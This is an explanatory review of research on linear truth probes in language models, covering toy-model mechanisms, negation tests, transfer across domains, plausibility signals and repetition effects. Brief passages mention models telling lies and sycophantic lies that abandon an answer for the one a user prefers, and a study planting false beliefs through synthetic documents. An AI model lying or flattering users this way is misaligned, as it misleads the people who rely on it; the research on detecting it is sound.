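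The artificial world exaggerates the incentive because both attributes in a sequence always have the same status. Based on the published rates for the annotated articles, knowing the status of one event mention reduces uncertainty about the status of another by only about 0.0003 bits on average. If all the mentions in an article had the same status, the reduction would be about 0.15 bits. A long article provides more evidence than a single mention, but the incentive in real text is probably still much weaker than in the artificial world.

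### How a small model computes the signal

The simplest model in the study is a transformer (the design behind most current language models) with one layer. At each position, a step called attention adds up transformed versions of the tokens so far, and a step called normalisation rescales the resulting list of numbers, or vector, to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues examined the trained model and found that it compares each attribute with the one it has memorised, roughly as follows.

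1. The subject "France" adds the vector for its memorised attribute, "Paris", and subtracts the vector for "France".
2. An attribute does the reverse. "Paris" adds the vector for the subject it belongs to, "France", and subtracts the vector for "Paris".
3. After "France, Paris", these contributions cancel. After "France, Rome", they leave (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), and nothing cancels.
4. Normalisation turns this difference in size into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can read.

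The cancellation need not be complete. If the subject vectors have weights α₁ and α₂ and the attribute vectors have weights β₁ and β₂, a match reduces the squared length of the sum by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is positive when the weights are positive.

A simplified example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the vector contains the four leftover pieces and a part that is the same in every sequence, such as a position marker. Each of these five parts has length 1, and they are all at right angles to one another. After a true pair, only the shared part remains, so the total length is 1. After a false pair, all five parts remain, so the length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. The shared part is 1 in both cases before rescaling. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 leaves it at 1 in the true case but shrinks it to 0.45 in the false case, so a probe that uses only this part, with a threshold of 0.7,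 separates the two perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the first attribute of this model.

The rescaling also improves the model's predictions. After a matching pair, the vector contains little besides the part that represents the next correct attribute, so rescaling enlarges that part and the model predicts the attribute with more confidence. After a mismatch, its prediction is more spread out, as it should be when the next attribute is random.

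### Memorising first, encoding truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version in which every part of the model could change, using 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, and at that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. A linear probe could not separate true from false until about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences. At roughly the same time, the model stopped predicting correct attributes after false ones. This order makes sense, because the model has to memorise facts before it can compare an attribute with them.

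Raising the share of true training sequences delayed the truth encoding, but it still appeared when 99.9% were true. It did not appear when all were true, because the model learned to attend only to the current subject and ignore the pair before it. In the simplest model, where attention always covers all earlier tokens equally, the separation appeared even when every training sequence was true. The comparison may therefore require little learning beyond memorisation, while false sequences make it useful to keep attending to the earlier pair.

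The same two phases appeared in small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. Each model's training data covered only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not explain why probes trained on some topics often work on others, as Azaria and Mitchell's did.

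### Tests on Llama 3 8B

If a large model also tracks truthfulness, false sentences at the start of a prompt should make it less likely to continue with a true one. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. Starting the prompt with two false sentences instead of two true ones cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 4.5.

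They then took the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 and added three times that difference to the model's activations. This steering tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences, and so partly undid the effect of those sentences. The truth direction therefore affects what the model writes.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two sentences that name the wrong language may set a pattern of naming wrong languages, which the model then continues. And because the researchers made the false sentences by swapping in another language, the right answer was usually also the one most strongly associated with the person. Steering towards "true" could have strengthened that association rather than anything more general.

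### "True" means most frequent

In the artificial world, the correct attribute of a subject is the one that follows it most often in the training data. The model learns about France only from sequences in which "Paris" usually follows "France", so the truth signal shows whether a statement agrees with most of what the model has read on the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the "truth" that earlier probing papers found in much the same way.

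For most facts, the majority is right, but people repeat some misconceptions more often than the corrections. Suppose that 100 training pages mention how much of the brain people use, and that 70 give the answer as "ten per cent" and 30 as "nearly all". A model that works like the toy model will memorise "ten per cent". When it later processes the misconception, the statement matches what it memorised, so the contributions cancel and the probe returns "true"; when it processes the correction, they do not cancel and the probe returns "false". Both results are wrong, and a better-fitted probe would not help.

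This is an inference from the mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test it, and their data could not show it, because their false attributes are random and no particular falsehood is common. But some evidence supports the individual steps. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship appears early in training. Warnings attached to a false claim may do little to offset its repetition. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that presented false claims as fact, with a notice at the top saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The models accepted the claims about as strongly as they did without the notice, except when the claims were egregious.

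### Consistent errors

The toy world also makes truth easy to find because its errors have no pattern. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what happens when errors do have one. He trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule in another, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac. He then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct and incorrect solutions, without using probes.

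The usual way to measure this is to compare the correct solution with one incorrect solution, but the comparison is biased. Suppose that an error can take ten forms. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov had relied on this comparison in an earlier version of the work, and he withdrew several of his conclusions after correcting it. The corrected measure adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

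share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each incorrect solution))

A model that only reproduces frequencies now scores exactly 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of comparisons with a single random error, but the correct solution's share was only 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the same problems. For a single false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four model sizes. It was closer to 50% when only solutions of equal length were compared, so the models had no clear preference either way.

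A follow-up with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters added errors whose form depended on a pattern in the problem, such as the last digit of one of its numbers. A model could predict which error would appear by learning this pattern.

| Type of error | Share of the correct solution, 86 million parameters | Share of the correct solution, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5% to 56.8% |
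| One false rule | 48.8% | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Chosen by a learnable pattern | – | 43.1% to 44.7% |

The last row does not mean that the false answer became more probable than the correct one. The 474-million-parameter model still favored the correct solution over the particular error that the pattern selected, by about 65 to 35. The correct solution's share of the total may have fallen because the model was less confident in the correct arithmetic. A rule that corrupted only the first multiplication was an exception to the result for single rules. It left the correct solution with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no established explanation for the difference. He originally expected models to favor truth because it is easier to compress than error, but his experiments did not confirm this.

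The experiments therefore suggest that prediction training modestly favours truth over errors that the model cannot predict. A model can learn a consistent error as well as it learns the truth, and may then prefer whichever appears more often in its training data. When solutions with a false rule made up 60% of the training data, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. The bias in pairwise comparisons does not affect these figures, because each problem had only one false solution. These results support the inference about misconceptions, which are consistent errors that many people repeat.

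### Truthful and untruthful personas

The other claims that appear alongside a statement could still help a model to identify a common misconception. Suppose that 40 of the 70 pages giving the figure as "ten per cent" (57%) contain other errors, compared with only 2 of the 30 giving it as "nearly all" (7%). A model that recognises those other errors could learn to associate "ten per cent" with unreliable pages, even though it appears on most pages.

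*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier account that relies on this kind of clustering. In this account, the training text comes from many sources. Reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and so do unreliable ones. The model learns to represent these groups as a truthful and an untruthful "persona". It infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text accordingly.

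Their first piece of evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the activations of Alpaca, a model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to follow instructions, as it processed each question. Before Alpaca generated any text, the probe predicted whether its answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, where 100% is perfect, which was above chance but far from reliable. The toy model's comparison cannot explain this result, because there was no answer yet to compare with memory. The question's wording could explain it, for example if the question contained a false assumption.

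Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. Its rate of truthful answers, as measured by an automatic grader, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and the same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not help. Since the test questions concerned different facts, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge. That could be a truthful persona, but it could also be a habit of answering "no". Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

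One experiment tested where a persona might come from by training small transformers on arithmetic from several simulated authors, each of whom used either the true or the false meaning of each operator. When some authors were mostly truthful about everything and others mostly untruthful, probes for truthfulness worked better on operators outside the probes' training data. The models also predicted that a truthful author would be right about an operator that this author had never used. When each author was truthful about different operators, the models did not extend truthfulness in this way, although their training data still included every true answer. They even predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong about the new operator.

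Ravfogel and colleagues present their co-occurrence hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona account, and both explanations require truthfulness to be correlated across statements. They differ in how the model detects a false statement. The toy model compares the statement with a memorised fact and needs no clues about its author, while a model that relies on personas could use style alone. A truth probe that reads a signal based on memorised associations would therefore classify a popular misconception as true in any style, whereas one that reads a signal based on style could do the same for any error written like an encyclopaedia entry. A large model could well use both, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their persona represents truth or superficial features of truthful text.

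### From small models to natural text

None of these experiments shows how a truth signal arises in a large model trained on natural text. The artificial sequences contain one kind of relation and random errors, while real text contains many relations, logical connections between facts, and believable errors. Joshi and colleagues gave each simulated author an explicit label, which real text often lacks. Krestnikov measured output probabilities, so his results do not show what a probe would find in the activations. None of the experiments ran the most direct test of the co-occurrence hypothesis, which would be to change how false statements cluster in natural training text and check whether a large model's truth signal changes too.

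The closest evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text. They gave the checkpoints series of true or false statements and measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the surrounding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
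|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memory and the truth signal mostly grew together, without the long gap seen in the toy model, possibly because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The researchers also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The signal built up gradually over many layers, so a large model probably computes it differently from the toy model, even if the incentive is the same.

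If the signal depends on memorised facts, larger models should have better truth signals because they can store more facts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on up to a million short statements about facts such as which branch of the army someone served in. They made false versions by swapping in an answer that was true of someone else. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.94. But larger models are also better at judging what is plausible, so the improvement does not favour one explanation of the signal over another.

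Other evidence suggests that more training does not steadily move a model from what sounds true to what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They showed each checkpoint correctly labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." The labels on the examples fit both truth and plausibility, which conflict in the test statements.

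Accuracy on this test rose and fell repeatedly between checkpoints, while performance on ordinary test sets remained stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. They measured the model's answers, which might not match what a probe would read from its activations. Still, the same pretraining run produced some checkpoints whose answers matched the facts and others whose answers were merely plausible, so a probing result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

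## Is a truth probe only measuring how probable or coherent a sentence is?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, so a truth probe may only measure the probability the model assigns to the words. This would explain high scores on ordinary test sets, where true statements are usually more probable than false ones. Testing this requires true statements to which the model assigns low probability and false ones to which it assigns high probability, and adding "not" to simple factual statements produces both.

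### Negated statements

A probe that measures text probability should get ordinary statements right and negated ones wrong. A model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so the probable sentence is false. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although hardly anyone would write it.

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each statement. The table shows the correlations for statements about cities and about Spanish words. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a detector that labels the more probable half of each set true, assuming equal numbers of true and false statements and log probabilities that follow a bell curve of the same width for each group.

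| A true statement from the set | Correlation of truth with log probability | Estimated accuracy of a detector that reads only probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | 0.85 | 95% |
| "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" | 0.95 | over 99% |
| "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | −0.63 | 21% |
| "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" | −0.89 | 3% |

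Random guessing would score 50% in every row. A probe that reads probability should score far below that on the negated sets, and no such probe could do well on all four sets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, which is how well simple inputs alone predict the answer. With text probability as the floor, a score of 95% on the ordinary city statements does not show that a truth probe reads anything more than probability.

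### Probes trained on text probability

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text probability. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each one with either the token the model ranked first or the one it ranked 100th. For example, a passage about the market for sweaters ends with the probable "for" in "the latent demand outlook for", and a programming question ends with the improbable "together" in "I have installed python 3.7 together". The passages state no facts to check, so a probe that learns to distinguish the two kinds of ending is detecting probability rather than truth.

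These probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than chance on sets where the two conflict. The signal they carried over to the new statements followed probability, even where that led away from truth. If the passages had simply been too unlike factual statements, the probes would have scored near 50% on every set.

Marks and Tegmark found that, by contrast, probes trained on truth labels in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B were generally accurate on unfamiliar datasets. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated Spanish translations, where a detector of text probability would be wrong almost every time.

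The training data for these probes included negations, so any reliance on probability would have increased their training error. The result therefore shows that the activations contain information about truth beyond text probability, and that probes can learn to use it when given suitable training data. It does not show that every high-scoring probe uses this information, and the gain from adding negations suggests that some rely partly on something else. It also does not show that probe scores are unaffected by unusual text, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle (2025)* reports that probes depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

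Marks and Tegmark's steering tests separate truth from probability less cleanly. One test tried to make a model label false translations TRUE. On its scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. With difference of means, the direction from ordinary and negated city statements scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. The direction from probable and improbable passages scored 0.70 and 0.68, which is surprisingly close for a direction that classifies truth badly. The gap was much wider in the opposite test, which tried to make true statements look false. There, the city direction scored 0.97 and 0.95, and the probability direction scored 0.54 and 0.27. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probability direction worked because they steered on ordinary translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95,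 but they leave the question open. Steering on negated translations would have been a better test.

### A general truth direction and a polarity direction

Negation had caused trouble for earlier probes, including Levinstein and Herrmann's, which did worse than chance on negated facts. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by proposing that two directions separate true statements from false ones. One works for all statements. The other depends on polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and it reverses when "not" appears. In their model, a statement's activation is roughly

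activation = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that type of statement, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and the polarity-dependent direction is t_P.

The formula shows how a probe can end up below chance. Among affirmative statements, true and false activations differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements minus its average for false ones is then proportional to

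(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets negated statements backwards, giving true ones a lower average score than false ones. If the two have equal length, the average scores are the same and the probe can do little better than guess. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers correctly to negated statements, even though it was trained without any. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even when the same activations contain a general truth direction, which a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate.

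In tests by Bürger and colleagues, a linear classifier detected lies written by the model itself with 93.8% accuracy across 52 scenarios. Later, *Social Priors (2026)* fitted the general direction once on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and applied it unchanged in 15 models, where it ranked 200 new true and false statements with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00. With a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, however, it typically caught only half of the positive cases.

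The sign of t_P in the formula is τp, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for both sentences about Australia. On statements like these, the polarity-dependent direction shows whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it, as we would expect if the direction represented learned association.

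### How association gives way to truth

Marks and Tegmark saw signs of such a change within LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. The two directions were at right angles in subsequent layers and aligned in later ones. They suggest that the model may first compute something like "close association" and later a more abstract property that fits both the statements and their negations.

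Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) compared the two directions layer by layer in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of equally strong directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

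They also trained a probe at each layer on affirmative city statements only. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones. The probes in the middle layers handled negations well.

This middle-layer success is better evidence that the probe isn't reading text probability than the success of probes trained on negations. Nothing in the affirmative training data penalized reading probability, yet the probe passed a test that a probe reading probability should fail. However, the correlation of −0.63 for negated city statements comes from LLaMA-2-70B and could differ in the model that Poulis and colleagues used. A near-perfect score can also mislead, because a probe in the early layers could get one while reading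 something that reverses under negation.

The transition seems to go further in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes worked on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. This was a low bar, because any AUC above 0.5 counted as working. In the 8B models, the probes read layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of the failures may reflect the choice of layer. But from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, so a badly chosen classifier probably doesn't explain the remaining failures.

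### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check but used the same facts about cities. A probe could almost perfectly judge statements about how many of two listed cities were in a given country. With three cities, the AUC fell to around 0.8, even for a probe trained on such statements, and longer lists lowered it only slightly more. A probe trained on two-city lists scored just 0.57 on five-city lists. The researchers suspect that the two-city version needs no counting, since the model can check each city separately.

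Arithmetic showed a similar limit. Probes could separate true from false equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but only in later layers than for facts, and results were much weaker for equations with two or three operations. The one-operation probe also separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25, even though the equations and city statements share almost no vocabulary.

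The breakdown is consistent with a signal that depends on recalled facts or associations, since a model is unlikely to have memorised "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany". It is also consistent with a signal that tracks truth, if the model cannot finish counting before the sentence ends. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' answers, and the harder statements were also longer, so their results do not show which explanation is correct. The transfer from sums is also consistent with either explanation, because a model that can add will also assign the highest probability to "52" as the ending.

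Even the way a statement was presented changed the truth direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement and "Answer:" after it produced a direction almost at right angles to the one from the statement alone. Two control prompts with other opening sentences changed the direction less. The question may bring in the model's own judgment of the statement, which can be wrong.

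### Transfer between subjects and tasks

If a model had a single truth direction, a probe trained on one subject should work on any other. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested this on models' answers to questions from seven datasets, training a probe on each dataset to tell correct answers from mistakes. The probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not work on other datasets.

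They also compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The closest pair, for the trivia sets TriviaQA and NQ, scored above 0.7. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? (2026)* found lower similarities in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. No two of its directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions had a similarity above 0.31.

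Azizian and colleagues found that training on more subjects did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the seven datasets still did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A probe trained on all seven at once did nearly as well as the separate probes, but so did a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights together. In a space of thousands of dimensions, directions at right angles barely interfere with each other, so a sum of seven specialised directions can look like one general direction.

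Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models contain both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on statements from any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer for the one a user prefers. A probe trained on all the domains and kinds of lie together did well on each.

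To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe was accurate in its own domain but close to chance in the others. They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity makes directions look less related than they are because activations vary along fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions and the rest add noise. A version that gives more weight to dimensions with more variation explained 98% of the differences in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version.

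Both accounts leave doubt about the general direction. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain, whereas Azizian and colleagues tested theirs on a seventh dataset it had not been trained on, but either probe could be a sum of specialised directions. In a steering test on a smaller Llama model, most specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting truth even if the model doesn't use it to produce true answers. Transfer also depends on format as well as subject. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

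### Would plausibility transfer too?

A probe that detects plausibility could transfer to new subjects just as well as one that detects truth. Suppose that truth and plausibility agree for 90% of the statements about cities, 90% of those about animals and 90% of those about medicine. A probe that learns plausibility from the cities will correctly classify 90% of the statements as true or false in all three subjects. Its transfer would rule out cues that belong to one subject, such as the name of a particular country, but would not show whether the probe had learned truth or plausibility.

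A probe's failure to transfer to a new dataset is just as hard to interpret, because it counts equally against a single truth direction and a single plausibility direction. Transfer is informative when the true statements in the new dataset are not consistently the more plausible ones. Negated statements separate truth from text probability in this way, so testing a probe on them is more informative than testing it on any number of new topics.

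Ying and colleagues partly separated truth from plausibility by asking a model to write false statements that sound plausible. They also filtered the statements by hand, though they acknowledge that model-written text may contain hidden cues. Their ethical examples, however, are not labelled by factual truth. "I told the jury the correct information" describes good behaviour, and its label does not depend on whether the event took place. If probes trained on facts rank such sentences above descriptions of bad behaviour, they must be responding to something broader than factual truth, perhaps whether a sentence fits what people expect or approve of.

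### Improbable, impossible and contradictory sentences

Models appear to have an internal signal for plausibility that is separate from text probability, which strengthens the plausibility explanation. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with "yesterday" is inconceivable, because the phrase makes no sense. People also draw these distinctions. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), they rated impossible and inconceivable events as almost equally unlikely, yet they could tell the two kinds apart.

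To find directions that separate each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took the difference between the categories' mean activations at the final full stop. Their training sentences, which included baking a cake inside a freezer and "inside a sigh", came from a set whose four categories appear about equally often in ordinary text. They then tested the directions on three other collections of sentences.

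In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. This also held for pairs designed to mislead. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so only word order makes the second absurd. In another pair, one sentence has a traveller funding scientific research and the other has a microscope funding it. Only the traveller could fund anything, although the microscope is more closely associated with science.

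The distinctions appeared in a consistent order, both during training and from layer to layer. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. If a truth probe relied on such signals, it might reject absurd falsehoods long before it could recognize a true statement about a strange event. Some of the directions also matched people's ratings of how likely an event was. These results show that linear probes can find plausibility of meaning in the activations and that it is distinct from the probability of the words, but they don't show that truth probes use these directions.

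Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied contradiction in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. He uses "coherent" to mean logically and conceptually consistent, rather than fitting the surrounding text. His 85 sentences came from 17 puzzles. One sentence says that a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its coherent counterpart says that someone has drawn a square inside a circle. Linear probes at layer 18 distinguished coherent sentences from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.50. Classifiers that used only length or wording scored at most 0.54. Lee kept all versions of a puzzle together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a puzzle from training.

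The experiment is small, and Lee acknowledges that every coherent sentence was a control written to contrast with a puzzle, so the probes may have detected some other difference between puzzles and controls. The model also labeled the sentences poorly. It called 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones, which suggests it was reacting to odd sentences in general more than recognizing contradictions.

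Even a reliable consistency signal could not replace a truth probe on ordinary test sets, because false statements like "Baghdad is in China" contain no contradiction. Probes classify such statements accurately. Falsehood may also not be the reverse of truth in the activations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes to recognise true and false statements in 16 models, and the two directions were not exact opposites.

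### What negation cannot separate

Negation does more than separate truth from text probability. It also excludes a probe that simply adds up an association and the presence of "not". Let *a* be +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they do not, and let *p* be the polarity, as before. A linear probe with access to only these two features gives the score

s = u a + v p + b

A linear probe that uses only association and negation scores a sentence as ua + vp + b, where a is 1 if the two places are associated and −1 if they aren't, and p is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The true statements "Paris is in France" (a = 1, p = 1) and "Paris is not in Australia" (a = −1, p = −1) have an average score of b. So do the false statements "Paris is not in France" (a = 1, p = −1) and "Paris is in Australia" (a = −1, p = 1). The probe therefore can't score both true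 statements above both false ones, whatever the weights u and v. A linear probe that succeeds must use something the model has already computed by combining the association with the negation.

That computed quantity could be truth or the plausibility of the whole claim. "Paris is not in Australia" is improbable as text, but it is true and also fits what a model has learned about Paris. The same holds for the other negated statements, because Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries and translations at random, and a random wrong pairing is almost always implausible.

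Misconceptions would distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks plausibility. Suppose a model associates Sydney more strongly than Canberra with being Australia's capital, and its truth signal follows that association but reverses when "not" appears. A probe that reads this signal will label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" false, and both labels will be wrong. The probe would still pass every negation test built from random substitutions. The experiments therefore rule out that successful truth probes read token probability alone, but not that they read learned associations, adjusted for negation, or the plausibility of a sentence's meaning.

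## Do repetition and familiar wording change how a model registers truth?

Negation changes a statement's meaning, but psychologists who study fluency keep the meaning fixed and vary how often people see the statement or how easily they can read it. Researchers can do much the same with a language model by repeating a statement in the prompt or rewording it to be less predictable. Neither change should affect a signal that tracks only whether the statement is true.

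### GPT-3 and a thousand people

The first test of repetition used a model's ratings rather than its activations. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". They recruited 1,000 people and ran GPT-3, an OpenAI model, 1,000 times, treating each run as a simulated participant. Each participant first rated 32 statements from 1 to 6, some for truth and others for interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). In a second round, each participant rated 32 statements, half of them repeated from the first round.

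GPT-3 keeps no memory between prompts, so the second prompt had to list the earlier statements with their ratings. The researchers considered training the model on the statements instead, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school.

They described the effect of earlier exposure with a straight line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average rating after earlier exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale. The offset is the rise for a statement rated 3.5 when new. A negative tilt means that statements rated higher when new rise less. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.54 in GPT-3 and 0.26 in people, and the tilt was −0.18 in GPT-3 and −0.15 in people. A statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would rise to about 2.8, and one it rated 5 would rise to about 5.3.

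The other three ratings were used to check whether repetition raised truth ratings specifically, as an illusory truth effect in the strict sense requires. Familiarity can also make people like something more or think it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, so repetition might have raised every rating. Griffin and colleagues found no significant offset for interest, sentiment or importance, in people or in GPT-3.

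The effect also disappeared in both people and GPT-3 when they had already rated the statement's truth in the first round. In people, this matches earlier studies in which an initial truth judgement weakened the effect. The explanation for GPT-3 may be simpler, because the second prompt included its earlier truth rating beside the statement and the model could copy it.

### Four newer models in a news feed

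Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, gave the same 100 statements to four newer models. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts, and could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other posts appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on truth and three other qualities. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the difference for truth minus the average difference for the other three qualities.

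| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment | Truth minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.977 | +0.607 | +0.083 | +0.699 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.012 | +1.184 | +0.534 | +0.380 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.097 | −0.149 | −0.107 | −0.322 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.041 | +0.003 | −0.256 | −0.080 | +0.07 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any others. They attribute the rise in Qwen's truth ratings to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more. Llama shows a small truth effect, while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano shows no truth effect, and the changes in its truth and importance ratings were not significant.

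These labels overstate the difference between Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's truth ratings also rose more than its other ratings did on average, and Gemma rated repeated statements as more cheerful, which has nothing to do with truth. Repetition probably raises both models' ratings in general, and their truth ratings by an additional amount. A rise of one point on a seven-point scale is about twice what Hasher and colleagues found in people.

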